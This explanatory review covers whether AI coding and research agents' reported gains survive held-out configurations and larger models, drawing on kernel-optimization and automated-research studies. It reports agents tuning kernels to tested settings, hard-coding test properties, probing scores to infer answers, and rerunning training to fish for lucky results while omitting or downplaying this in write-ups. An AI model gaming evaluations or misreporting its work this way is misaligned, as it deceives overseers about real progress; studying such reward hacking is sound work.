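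For some of Meta's kernels, the main benefit is avoiding a network trip rather than running faster in isolation. Before a model can rank advertisements, it has to convert raw data into a usable form, which can involve more than 200 different operations. If the accelerator chip lacks a kernel for even one of them, Meta may have to do that work on separate servers. *KernelEvolve* estimates that the network trip adds 10 to 20 milliseconds to a request that has to finish in under 100. A new kernel that runs no faster than the old code on those servers could still avoid this delay, but a benchmark that timed only the kernel would show no improvement.

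## Do agents' gains hold on inputs they never saw?

Gains usually hold on unseen inputs, but failures are common. In Gallego's study, 30% of the kernels that got faster during the search lost their gain on a configuration the search never used. In a larger benchmark, kernels mostly stayed correct on new inputs when agents started from a working kernel, but broke more often when agents wrote them from scratch.

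A held-out test takes much less setup and GPU time than running a full workload. Installing a kernel in a real model requires the model, its training code or serving engine, and often hours of GPU time. A held-out test only reruns the existing benchmark with different settings. *Metal-Sci* (Gallego, 2026) puts the GPU time at seconds per task.

### Twenty-two tasks with a hidden configuration

*Metal-Sci* supplied ten of the study's tasks, which are scientific computing problems such as simulating fluids, magnets and molecules. Gallego added twelve cryptographic tasks. The kernels are written in Metal, Apple's programming language for GPUs, and all ran on the M1 Pro chip.

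Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 each worked on the tasks separately, usually for 10 to 15 rounds. Each round measured the new kernel on three configurations. The kernel's score was its speed as a fraction of the chip's theoretical maximum, averaged over the three, and a single wrong output reduced the score to zero. The fourth configuration stayed hidden until the end.

Of the 65 searches that finished, 53 ended with a kernel at least 1.05 times as fast as the starting version, which Gallego counts as a win. On the hidden configuration, 37 of those kernels were correct and still at least 1.05 times as fast. The 16 that failed were nine of the 32 cryptographic wins and seven of the 21 scientific ones.

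A kernel can lose most of its speedup on the hidden configuration and still pass, as one of Opus's did when its speedup fell from 8.36× to 1.18×. Other kernels had larger speedups on the hidden configuration than on the measured ones, including a statistical sampler by Gemini that went from 10.7× to 17.6×.

The 30% is a rough figure because Gallego ran each combination of task and model only once. With 53 wins, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 20% to 44%. The results also don't support a ranking of the models. Opus and GPT-5.5 had six failures each and Gemini had four, but all of Gemini's were on the cryptographic tasks, so testing only the scientific tasks would have shown no failures for Gemini.

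### The sumcheck kernel

The clearest failure is the sumcheck kernel, whose speedup fell from 8.14× to 0.90× on the hidden configuration. The kernel performs one round of sumcheck, a procedure for proving that a long sum is correct without making the other party add it up. Each term in the sum is a product of *d* numbers, taken from *d* tables, and the kernel has a fast path for *d* = 2.

With only two tables, the calculation is short enough to write out in full, so in the fourth round Opus replaced the general loop with three multiplications for that case. Every other value of *d* went to a general branch, which gave correct answers, but the search did not reward making it faster.

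The task instructions prohibited hard-coding values like *d* in the compiled code. The kernel complied with the wording, because it read *d* at runtime and then checked whether *d* was 2. Gallego concludes that such rules don't help, since a model can follow them exactly and still tune its code to the test.

The hidden configuration changed *d* to 3, but it also changed the prime used for all the arithmetic, so the result doesn't show which change caused the slowdown. Gallego repeated the search with the same model, and this time the winning kernel had no special path for *d* = 2. It still ran 5.3 times as fast on the measured configurations and 0.89 times as fast on the hidden one, because Opus had improved the multiplication routine only for the tested prime. In further tests, this second kernel ran 3.7 to 11 times as fast with the tested prime and 0.85 to 1.17 times as fast with the other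 one.

GPT-5.5's kernel for the same task generalized better, with a speedup of 10.1× on the measured configurations and 4.28× on the hidden one.

### A slowdown with no branch to find

Another of Opus's kernels failed more badly, although it contained no special case for the tested settings. The task was carry-less multiplication, which is used in cryptography and skips the carrying step. Opus rewrote a shared subroutine so that each GPU thread looked up partial results in its own 16-entry table.

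In the tested configurations, the compiler copied this subroutine into each thread's code three times, and the kernel ran 2.10 times as fast as the original. The hidden configuration used numbers twice as long and needed 15 copies. The tables then no longer fit in the registers, the GPU's fastest storage, and spilled into slower memory. The kernel's output was still correct, but it ran at 0.34 times the original speed.

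A reviewer searching this code for suspicious conditions would find none. Opus never mentioned the longer numbers in its ten rounds of notes. Gallego calls the kernel a fingerprint, his term for code whose behavior depends on which configuration it is running, because the search had tuned it to the measured settings. Its behavior could also be an ordinary side effect, like that of the memory-copying routines at Google that took up too much of the cache. When Gallego reran this search, all ten new versions were slower than the original even on the measured configurations, so there was no gain to test.

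### The audit of the failures

Gallego had Claude Fable 5 examine all 16 failures, with access to the code and the full record of each search. The model had to support every verdict with specific code or a measurement, and Gallego reviewed the results. The table also includes four kernels that passed the check because the task description had disclosed the hidden configuration.

| Finding | Kernels | Result on the hidden configuration |
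|---|---|---|
| Tuned to the tested configurations | 9 | Failed |
| Wrong output on a path the tests never ran | 2 | Failed |
| Strategy that suited only the tested data or sizes | 3 | Failed |
| Harmless, with no room for a gain | 2 | Failed |
| Special path for the disclosed configuration | 4 | Passed |

The largest slowdown among the nine tuned kernels was in a Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies. GPT-5.5 wrote fast routines for the three tested grid sizes, with sides of 32, 64 and 128, and the kernel ran 2.95 times as fast as the original on them. The kernel handled any other size with a textbook method that needs far more arithmetic. On the hidden size, 256, that method did about 32 times as much arithmetic per output as the original, and the kernel ran at 0.23 times the original speed.

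Correctness tests would not have caught most of the 16 failures, since only two kernels gave wrong answers. In the sampler task, Opus wrote versions for problems with 8, 16 and 32 dimensions and sent everything else to the version for 32. The hidden problem had 24 dimensions, so the kernel processed entries that didn't exist. The other wrong kernel, by Gemini, had a speedup of 36.5× on the tested prime. Gemini had also written code for another prime, but a constant in that code was wrong by 5 in about 9 billion. Gallego counts both kernels as gaming, a label that doesn't require intent in his study. The wrong constant looks to me more like an ordinary bug in code that nobody had run.

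Two of the three overfit strategies showed warning signs at the measured sizes. Opus's kernel for a simulation of magnetism was slower than the original at the two larger measured sizes (0.96×), but it gained enough at the smallest to raise the average. At the hidden size, it ran at 0.94×. A loop that rejected any slowdown on a measured configuration would have discarded this kernel without a held-out test.

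Some of the small slowdowns may be noise. In two searches on a heat-flow task in *Metal-Sci*, no version beat the starting kernel, so the starting kernel was also the final one. Timed against itself on the hidden size, it came out at 0.86× and 0.82×. The cryptographic timings are mostly steadier, and in three of the four tasks where Gallego repeated the measurements, the overall score typically varied by less than 1%. So a drop from 2.95× to 0.23× is convincing, but GPT-5.5's drop from 1.09× to 0.88× on the magnetism task would be weak evidence without the code, which did contain branches for the tested sizes.

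The classification is also uncertain. A second AI auditor, which didn't know the first one's verdicts, graded 21 kernels and agreed with the first on 15. Most disagreements were over borderline cases, including the carry-less multiplication kernel, which could be classed as a fingerprint or an overfit strategy.

### Fingerprints that passed

Three of the twelve cryptographic task descriptions accidentally revealed the hidden configuration. One task was a calculation used in two cryptographic standards, Kyber and Dilithium, which have different moduli. The tests used Kyber's modulus, 3329, and the hidden configuration used Dilithium's, 8380417. The description mentioned both, and GPT-5.5 wrote a separate fast routine for each. Its kernel was 3.92 times as fast on the measured configurations and 4.08 times as fast on the hidden one.

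The speedup is real for anyone who uses those two standards, but the held-out test no longer measured whether it would extend to an unfamiliar setting. Gallego found four such kernels, all counted as successes in the 30% figure.

Listing the possible values isn't always gaming. On a task with two message lengths, Opus sent both through the same optimized routine, with gains of 17.3× on the measured length and 17.5× on the hidden one. Gallego considers this a genuine improvement. To him, gaming means naming the configurations and optimizing only the ones that will be measured.

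To test whether the disclosure had caused the special paths, he reran the three tasks with all three models, once with the original description and once with the hidden configuration removed from it. Four of the nine winning kernels had a special path for the hidden configuration with the original description, and none of those four did after the removal. One other kernel, written by GPT-5.5, gained such a path even though the model wasn't told the value. GPT-5.5 had optimized for a range of message lengths that included the hidden one, which is a published standard, and its kernel ran about 20.8 times as fast on both the measured and hidden lengths.

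Removing the disclosure had a clearer effect on how the models wrote their code than on how many kernels passed. Seven of nine passed with the disclosure and eight of nine without it. Gallego emphasizes GPT-5.5's kernel for the Kyber task, which fell from 2.31× on the hidden configuration to 0.68× when the model was no longer told that configuration in advance. But the other two models did better on that task without the disclosure. Opus went from a wrong answer to 2.29× and Gemini from 0.54× to 2.17×, although both had passed in the original study with the same disclosed description. With one run per condition, much of this could be luck in the search.

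### The check as a detector

Gallego doesn't calculate how well the held-out test detects gaming, but his counts allow an estimate. The audit identified 15 fingerprints: the nine tuned kernels, the two with wrong untested paths and the four that passed the test. The test caught 11 of the 15, or 73%. It flagged 16 kernels, so 69% of its flags were gaming by his classification. The other five were overfit or harmless.

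The 73% is probably too high. The audit covered every kernel that failed but only five of the 37 that passed, so the other 32 may contain fingerprints that happened to work on the hidden configuration. If four of them do, the test would have caught 11 of 19, or 58%. But all four known misses came from the disclosed descriptions, which a careful benchmark designer can withhold.

The share of flags that were gaming depends on how borderline kernels are classified. The second auditor disagreed about whether two of the nine tuned kernels should count as overfit rather than gaming, because Opus and Gemini had added no condition that detected the test. Reclassifying them would leave nine gaming kernels among the 16 flags, or 56%. An engineer who only wants to know whether a speedup will last can act on all 16 flags, but someone investigating a model for reward hacking would have to read the code.

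### Improving a kernel and writing one from scratch

Younesian, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentKernelArena*, ran a similar test on a much larger set of tasks. Their benchmark comes from the chip company AMD and has 196 tasks of three kinds:

- In 24 tasks, the agent speeds up an existing kernel in HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA.
- In 148 tasks, it speeds up an existing kernel in Triton, a higher-level language for GPU programming.
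- In 24 tasks, it receives ordinary PyTorch code and has to write a HIP kernel from scratch.

They tested eight combinations of agent and model, including Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, three times each. The agents could see several input shapes while they worked. A separate AI agent then prepared eight new configurations per task, such as much larger inputs, very small ones, or awkward sizes like 37 and 4,003.

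An existing kernel may itself fail on unusual inputs, so the researchers ran both the original and the agent's version on the new configurations. Their main measure is the share of tasks where the agent's version was correct, counting only those where the original was:

| Kind of task | Share still correct on new configurations |
|---|---|
| HIP kernel improved | 93.6% to 100% |
| Triton kernel improved | 90.9% to 99.4% |
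| HIP kernel written from PyTorch | 59.7% to 90.3% |

(The ranges cover the eight combinations of agent and model.)

Among kernels that worked on both sets of inputs, speedups mostly carried over too. The average Triton speedup changed by less than 10% for every agent, and some agents' HIP kernels had average speedups more than 20% higher on the new inputs.

An existing kernel usually handles varying input sizes, so an agent that edits it starts with that support. An agent writing a kernel from scratch has to decide which sizes to support, and some agents set limits based on the shapes they had seen. Cursor, using Opus 4.7, wrote a kernel that was 9.6 times as fast as PyTorch but could handle only 32 rows. On a new input with 64 rows, it stopped with an error message. Edited kernels occasionally had the same problem. Claude Code made an existing kernel 28.9 times as fast, but the new version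 was limited to 32 categories and failed on an input with 37.

The lowest figure, 59.7%, may exaggerate the problem. Cursor with GPT-5.4 had the most failures on new inputs in the from-scratch tasks, between 8 and 11 out of 24 per run. But about seven of its 24 kernels per run never compiled, and the measure's definition doesn't exclude such kernels. If the researchers counted them as failures, only one to four of this agent's working kernels per run broke on the new inputs.

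Younesian and colleagues' results look better than Gallego's partly because they report correctness and average speed, while he judges the speed of each kernel. Fourteen of his 16 failures gave correct output and would count as successes in the table above. Stronger selection pressure in Gallego's loop may also contribute to the difference. He used 10 to 15 scored rounds, compared with about three versions per task in the other study, but neither study varied the number of rounds to test its effect.

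Users of the AMD benchmark won't see these failures unless they run the held-out test. AMD's *Evaluate kernels on held-out shapes* (2026) describes it as an optional step, started by hand after a normal run.

### When code is allowed to fit the test

Zhang and colleagues don't think a kernel should have to work well at other sizes, because they argue that a test with different shapes measures robustness rather than the quality of the optimization. A GPU programmer uses the exact dimensions to decide how to divide the work among threads, how much fast memory to reserve and how many numbers to load at once. Zhang and colleagues see this as the main reason handwritten kernels beat general library code. They don't think the same reasoning justifies relying on the values in the test data, as GPT-5.5's ReLU kernel did.

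A kernel that is fast only at certain layer sizes will still deliver its full gain in a deployed model that uses those same sizes millions of times. This argument doesn't apply to Gallego's tasks, because the instructions explicitly required code that works for any valid setting.

Testing at one size can also hide plain errors. *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (2026) points out that KernelBench checks each kernel on five random inputs, all of the same shape. Kernels process data in fixed-size blocks, and when the data doesn't fill the last block, the code has to handle the empty positions. In softmax, an operation that turns numbers into probabilities, a typical mistake is to fill those positions with zero instead of negative infinity. The error has no effect when the data fills every block exactly.

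The paper's test program varies the shapes according to each operation's rules. It caught all nine kernels with planted errors and passed all 15 correct ones. This supports the method, but planted errors don't show how often models make such mistakes on their own.

In ordinary software, inputs vary more and narrow tuning is harder to defend. *SWE-FFICIENCY* (Ma, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 498 tasks from nine widely used Python libraries, such as NumPy and pandas. In each task, the agent had to speed up a slow workload by editing the library, and the edited library had to pass its existing tests.

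Agents often hard-coded properties of the workload, such as the expected shape or type of the data. Some edits also broke the library for other users. One changed a pandas function that applies a calculation to groups of rows so that it returned its input unchanged. Another replaced a basic NumPy function for every program that used it.

In a less extreme case, the gain depended on the data. Comparing columns in pandas was slow because the library first converted the results to a general-purpose format. A human expert avoided the conversion and made the workload 20.5 times as fast. Claude 3.7 Sonnet instead added a shortcut for columns with no missing values, which made it 2.3 times as fast. The shortcut is a valid optimization, but only for data that meets that condition.

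Ma and colleagues don't say how common this overfitting was. They also didn't time the edits on altered workloads, so their conclusion that the gains would disappear is based on reading the code. They allow tuning to the size or type of the input, because human experts often do the same in these libraries.

### Features that work alone and fail together

Zhao and colleagues apply the held-out test to correctness in the main part of *SpecBench*. In each of the benchmark's 30 tasks, an agent builds a complete program. The benchmark's own solutions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating system kernel.

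The agent can see tests of individual features, while the hidden tests combine those features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a hidden test might join two tables and then group the result in a single query. According to the written specification, people will use the features together, and the benchmark's own solution passes every test. Zhao and colleagues define the reward hacking gap as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, regardless of the agent's intent.

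Across about 2,000 runs, nearly all the agents did very well on the visible tests, so those scores barely distinguished strong models from weak ones. Scores on the hidden tests varied widely, and weaker models had larger gaps between their visible and hidden scores. Claude Code's gap was between 43 and 48 percentage points with each of three search methods. More search steps didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often became worse.

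The gap also grew with program size. Zhao and colleagues found that the 90th-percentile gap, which only the worst tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000. They suggest that the number of possible interactions between features grows much faster than the number of features. Size is still a poor predictor of the gap for any one task, since it explained only about a fifth of the variation.

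The most extreme example, with a gap of 97 points, was the C "compiler" that looked up stored answers, but such deliberate exploits were rare. A more typical failure was a database with separate code for each command. It passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code for grouping rows couldn't find columns that a join had added.

Calling that database a reward hack stretches the term. Combined tests are harder than single ones, so a program with ordinary bugs will have a gap even if nobody optimized it against the tests. If three features each work 90% of the time and fail independently, a test that needs all three will pass 73% of the time. Even the genuine C compiler that lost to the lookup table had a gap of 10 points. When Zhao and colleagues gave agents some combined tests to work with, the database's gap fell from 35 points to 9, although the C compiler's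 grew. Much of the database's gap therefore came from agents having no combined tests to work with.

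## Do research agents' findings hold at larger scale?

Some of the improvements that research agents find in small models also work in larger ones. But researchers have tested only a few of them on larger models, mostly ones a few times the size, and one test on a production model showed no measurable gain.

A research agent tries to improve how a model learns, for example by changing the training data, the settings or the training algorithm. Training a large model for every idea would cost too much, so the agent tests its ideas on a small model or in a short training run. Checking whether the gains survive means applying the successful ideas to a large model.

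### Optimizers designed by people

Human researchers' findings can also fail to hold at larger scale. The best evidence on this comes from research on optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a model's parameters (the numbers it learns) after each batch of training data. AdamW has long been the usual optimizer for language models, and papers proposing a replacement commonly claim speedups of 1.4× to 2×.

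*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) compared ten optimizers against a carefully tuned AdamW on models of 0.1 to 1.2 billion parameters. The largest speedup over AdamW was 1.4×, on the smallest models. At 1.2 billion parameters, the largest was about 1.1×.

These speedups measure savings in data rather than time. The researchers fitted a curve to AdamW's results and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to reach the same loss (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) as another optimizer. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens (pieces of words) and the other optimizer needs 10 billion, the speedup is 1.4×. The fastest optimizers also do more computation per step. With a good implementation, this overhead is under 10%, but an overhead near 10% would cancel a 1.1× speedup.

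Many of the 2× claims relied on comparisons with weak baselines. Several earlier papers had trained AdamW with settings from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. When Wen, Hall and colleagues tuned only the learning rate, AdamW became up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters. A new optimizer that beat the old recipe by 2× could therefore have been no faster than AdamW with a tuned learning rate.

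A baseline can be weak even after tuning. The experiments that introduced the Sophia optimizer used a tuned learning rate for the baseline, AdamW, but didn't fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower than usual. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models under half a billion parameters.

The remaining gains, from optimizers such as Muon and SOAP, were real on small models but shrank as the models grew. At 1.2 billion parameters, Muon still reached a slightly lower loss than AdamW but no longer did better on practical benchmarks, averaging 66.98 to AdamW's 67.15. An extrapolation to 7 billion parameters put Muon slightly behind on loss too.

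Other researchers dispute the shrinkage. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) reports that Muon, SOAP and a related optimizer stayed about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The gains held when the researchers adjusted the learning rate and weight decay by fixed rules as the model got wider. Wen, Hall and colleagues had instead tuned each optimizer on models of up to about half a billion parameters and extrapolated the best settings to 1.2 billion. They checked the extrapolation with a full search at that size, but only for AdamW. If Muon's settings were slightly off, that alone would have removed some of its gain. The two studies also used different training data, so I wouldn't treat either figure as settled.

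Whether a finding holds in longer training has to be tested separately from whether it holds in larger models. *Optimizer Memory Schedules for Outscaling the Overtraining Axis* (2026) found that AdamW needed 1.4 to 1.7 times as much data as Muon across most training lengths, and Muon's advantage did not clearly shrink in longer runs. ADANA, another optimizer in that study, trailed Muon and SOAP in short runs but caught up with Muon as training got longer, so an agent that judged ideas by short runs would have discarded it.

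Some small-scale findings make it into large models. According to *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, the Muon optimizer came out of a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, where it cut training time by 21% in October 2024. The developers of Kimi K2, a large Chinese model, later trained it with a variant of Muon.

### Autoresearch and the speedruns

In March 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy ran his agent system, autoresearch, for about two days on a 12-layer model in nanochat, his open-source project for training small language models. gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026) reports that the agent tried roughly 700 changes, about 20 of which lowered the loss on held-out data. The gains added up when Karpathy combined the changes, and they carried over to a 24-layer model. The time needed to train a model as capable as GPT-2 fell by about 11%,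 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

After 700 attempts, a few changes will probably look helpful by luck. The 24-layer model was a fresh test, so luck on the small model can't explain the 11% gain. But the changes were tested together, and a bundle of 20 can produce a gain even if half of them do nothing.

The design of nanochat probably helped. The user chooses the number of layers, and nanochat sets the model's width, learning rate adjustments and training length to match. This automatic rescaling reduces the risk of badly scaled settings, which may be why Muon lost its gain at 1.2 billion parameters. The project's leaderboard also accepts only changes that are "principled enough to generalize across model depths".

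The larger model is still tiny by current standards, and Karpathy's result says little about models that take months to train.

Prime Intellect, a company that develops open AI models, ran a larger search on a similar problem. Its agents tried to reach a target loss in as few training steps as possible, and could change only the optimizer, schedules, starting values and some other settings. After about 10,000 runs and 14,000 GPU-hours, Anthropic's Claude Opus held the record at 2,930 steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990.

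With so many runs, a 2% gain could easily come from a lucky seed, the number that determines the random choices in a training run. Bakouch (2026) explains in *the era of (auto) research* that a record therefore had to pass a statistical threshold. The threshold addresses luck, but a record that passes may still fail on a larger model. In a later experiment with newer models and no internet access, Prime Intellect found that none of the runs produced a fundamentally new method. The winning ingredients all resembled published ones, so researchers have some idea of how they behave elsewhere.

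### Anthropic's automated researchers

Anthropic tested an agent's finding from a small model on a production one. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 an open problem in AI safety, how to train a strong model when only a weaker one can label the training data. The weak model stands in for people who may one day have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

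The score was the "performance gap recovered". Suppose the weak model gets 60% of answers right, and the strong model would get 80% if trained on correct labels. A method that brings the strong model to 70% using the weak model's labels recovers half the gap and scores 0.5. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies people preferred. The weak model had half a billion parameters and the strong one had four billion.

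Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. However, they could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so test-set scores guided their search. The researchers therefore tried two of the agents' best methods on new kinds of data. The top method scored 0.94 on judging math answers and 0.47 on judging code, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). The other scored 0.75 on math but made the strong model worse on code.

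The production test used Claude Sonnet 4 and Anthropic's own training system. The improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

The technical post by Wen, Qiu and colleagues identifies the tested method as one that had scored 0.78 on the small models, different from the method that scored 0.97. Anthropic's announcement describes the tested method as the agents' most effective one, so readers could easily conclude that the 0.97 method failed at scale. Nobody has published a production test of the 0.97 method.

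The test also changed the data and the training system, as well as the size of the model. The method relies on the strong model's initial judgments of which reply is better, and these were too weak on the production data to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they elicited these judgments poorly, because they asked for only a one-letter answer and didn't let the model reason first. They tried one idea on one model, so the result can't show whether the agents' methods generally become less effective at larger scale.

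A follow-up study, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had better results. It used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behavior, such as deception and flattery. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for most of the behaviors, testing each with about 30 minutes of training on one GPU. The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score.

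Chen and colleagues then applied a leading method for each behavior to a model 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. All ten behaviors still improved on a benchmark the agents had never seen. In four cases the larger model came from a different family, which makes the result more convincing. However, the benchmark wasn't a fully independent test, because the researchers had used the small models' results on it to choose the methods. They also ran simulated conversations that they hadn't used for that choice, and the methods beat the untrained models in almost all of these, at both sizes.

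Unlike in the first study, these agents had to improve three to five benchmarks at once. The score was a geometric mean, so a method scored zero if it left any benchmark unimproved. When agents optimized a single benchmark instead, the gains didn't generalize. Requiring improvement on several benchmarks may explain some of the better transfer, but the tasks were different too, and the largest model in the transfer test had only 14 billion parameters.

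### Agents with nothing to scale up

Two other tests in 2026 gave agents harder research problems, and the agents mostly failed before scale became an issue.

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) describe an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to invent a technique for the later stages of training. Each model had 3,000 GPU-hours. Epoch AI compared their results with SDPO, a recent human technique in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

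Fable 5's technique produced no improvement. Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but it made training much slower. When Epoch AI compared the methods after similar amounts of time, the figure fell to 15%. Sol also seemed to have copied its method from earlier work.

Fable 5 and Sol both inflated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs until one came out well. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and mentioned them only in passing in its write-up. Sol's write-up didn't mention its reruns. The transcripts show that both models knew the reruns would inflate their scores, although Owen and Bye are unsure how far this was deliberate cheating rather than confusion.

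*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) takes its questions from two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. Agents had six days and thousands of dollars of computing time to answer the central question of each paper, and the researchers who wrote the papers graded the work. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. Two papers are a very small sample, but the design improves on the speedruns by not giving agents a single metric to optimize.

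### Why a gain disappears

A finding that fails in a large model may have come from a lucky run, a weak baseline, a real effect that fades with scale, or a hack. Researchers can check for the first two without a large model by repeating the winning run with new seeds and tuning the old method as thoroughly as the new one. If the gain survives both checks but vanishes in the larger model, the effect probably faded with scale, or else the larger model needed different settings.

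A weak baseline matters less if the only goal is a better training recipe. Many of the changes in a search like Karpathy's amount to better tuning, which is useful to anyone who trains the model. A weak baseline becomes misleading when a researcher credits the gain to a new method, as with the optimizers that beat GPT-3's old settings.

An agent can game its score by rerunning the same method until it gets lucky. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of their agents' 1,601 attempts, and 26 of those were reruns of this kind. One agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". Testing with new seeds would remove the false gain whether it was deliberate or accidental, but only the transcript shows which it was. Even without cheating, the best of 150 noisy scores will be too high, as the researchers point out about their own results.

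Other hacks need different tests. In the first Anthropic study, agents worked out the correct answers to the five examples they were least sure about by changing one prediction at a time and watching whether the score rose. That gain would disappear on a new test set. But some agents found shortcuts in the data. In the math task, the most common answer to a problem was often right, so an agent could ignore the weak model entirely. Wen, Qiu and colleagues warn that methods of this kind also did well on their harder held-out problems, which shared the same patterns.

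If a research agent's training method fails at larger scale, that is weaker evidence of hacking than if an optimized kernel fails in the full program. A kernel performs the same operation in the benchmark and in the full program, and Amdahl's law gives at least a rough idea of how much time it should save. No comparable law predicts how much a training method should improve a model ten times as large. Gains from legitimate methods often shrink at scale, so it isn't unusual for the gains from an agent's method to shrink too.

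A failure to hold up is weaker evidence of a hack when honest results often fail too. In an invented example, 90% of hacked kernels lose their gain in a full workload, and 90% of hacked research findings fade at scale. If 20% of honest kernels also lose their gain, a failure multiplies the odds of a hack by 4.5. If 60% of honest findings also fade, a failure multiplies the odds by only 1.5.

The people or agents who run the larger test can also make mistakes. Epoch AI later tested Claude Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the SDPO paper during training. The model tried to implement SDPO, got several negative results and gave up, even though the technique works. Anyone who saw only those experiments would have concluded that the original gain wasn't real.

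### The cost of a confirming run

An engineer can check a kernel's speedup by timing it again in seconds. Repeating a training run takes much longer and costs more, even for a small model. A full nanochat run takes two hours on eight Nvidia H100 GPUs and costs about $48 by the project's estimate, which is cheap enough to repeat several times.

Training costs rise quickly with model size. OpenRSI, a project that builds tests for research agents, has a task that involves training models from 550 million to 2.5 billion parameters. One run takes 18,432 H100-hours, which would cost about $55,000 at nanochat's rate of $3 an hour. With a single run, researchers would struggle to tell a gain of a few percent from luck. Five repeats would cost over $270,000, and 2.5 billion parameters is still small.

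They can instead train several small models and extrapolate, as in the prediction for Muon at 7 billion parameters. This takes much less compute, but the disagreement over Muon shows how sensitive such predictions may be to the settings.

Another option is to let the agent work on the large model from the start. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its safety training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best closed 65% of the gap to a perfect safety score, compared with 72% for the released model. The findings didn't have to carry over from a smaller model, but the agent had optimized for the same kind of simulated conversations that produced the final score. The researchers also didn't test whether the improvement would last through further training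 on other tasks.

A research agent's internal score can be unreliable even when the agent works at full size. *A Evolve Training* describes an automated system that spent several weeks improving a 30-billion-parameter model for a public reasoning contest. In the model's weakest area, new versions kept setting records on the system's internal test while their score on the external test stayed the same. The system detected the mismatch and stopped selecting for a higher internal score. Its final model scored 0.86 in the contest, just behind the best human entry at 0.87.

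## When does the check flag an honest gain?

A survival check can easily flag an honest gain if the component takes up little of the program's running time. Some rules require a larger improvement than such a component could produce, and even under a lenient rule, a small improvement may be indistinguishable from noise.

### What half a speedup means

Suppose a kernel accounts for 10% of a model's training time, and an agent honestly makes it twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, training should run 1.053 times as fast. Srikanth and colleagues count a kernel as reward hacking if less than half of its isolated speedup "survives inside training", but they don't say exactly what they timed during training. If they timed only the kernel, it would still be twice as fast and would pass. If they timed the whole training loop, the 100% increase in speed would shrink to 5.3%, and their rule would flag the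 kernel.

The paper's wording suggests that the test measures the speed of the whole training loop. The paper says that its test follows the design of Zhao and colleagues, who measured the speed of training as a whole. But it also refers to the speedup that the kernel "actually delivers inside the training loop", which could mean the speedup of either the whole loop or the kernel itself.

If they did time the whole loop, the rule is very hard to satisfy. For a kernel with share *p* and local speedup *s*, the loop has to gain at least half as much speed as the kernel did:

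1 / (1 − *p* + *p*/*s*) − 1 ≥ (*s* − 1) / 2

This simplifies to *p* ≥ *s*/(*s* + 1). A kernel with a 1.2× speedup passes only if it takes up at least 55% of the training time. A 2× speedup needs a share of 67%, and a 10× speedup needs 91%. Making a kernel faster still can therefore turn a pass into a flag. If a kernel takes 60% of the training time, a 1.2× speedup makes training 1.11 times as fast and passes, but a 2× speedup makes training 1.43 times as fast and is flagged.

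Few single operations take more than half of a training run, so on this reading the rule should flag almost every kernel with an isolated speedup above 1.02×. Yet it flagged only 12 of the 38 pairs for the latest agent. Either that agent rarely got an isolated speedup above 1.02×, or the researchers timed the kernels inside the full training run. Knowing how many pairs exceeded 1.02× would help show which explanation is right.

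"Half of that speedup" could also mean half of the ratio. A 2× kernel would then pass as long as it didn't slow training down, and a 1.5× kernel would fail only if training ran below 0.75 times its old speed. That rule would pass nearly every modest honest gain, but also many kernels that slow training down.

A few verdicts also seem to have changed between versions of the study. Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post on the first announcement in July, reports hacking rates of 63% for the starting agent, 34% for the latest one and 42% for the human-built one. The rates in the later paper are eight, two and three percentage points lower. If both versions used 38 pairs, the counts fell by three, one and one. Noqta doesn't explain why the original figures were higher, but either new timings or a small change to the rule could account for the difference.

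The rule that Zhao and colleagues used avoids the problem of small shares in principle. It flags a kernel only if training gets no faster, and an honest speedup should always make training somewhat faster. But the predicted improvement can be so close to zero that noise determines whether the rule flags the kernel.

### When noise decides the result

Suppose a kernel takes up 1% of the training time and an agent makes it 1.2 times as fast. The predicted saving is 0.01 × (1 − 1/1.2), or 0.17%, which makes training 1.0017 times as fast. Suppose also that training time varies from run to run with a standard deviation *σ* of 1%, and that researchers time *n* = 3 runs with the old kernel and three with the new one. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is

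*σ*√(2/*n*) = 1% × √(2/3) = 0.82%

The saving is only about a fifth of the standard error. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the new kernel will look no faster than the old one with probability Φ(−0.17/0.82), or 42%, where Φ(*z*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. A rule with its threshold at exactly 1.0× would therefore flag this honest gain 42% of the time.

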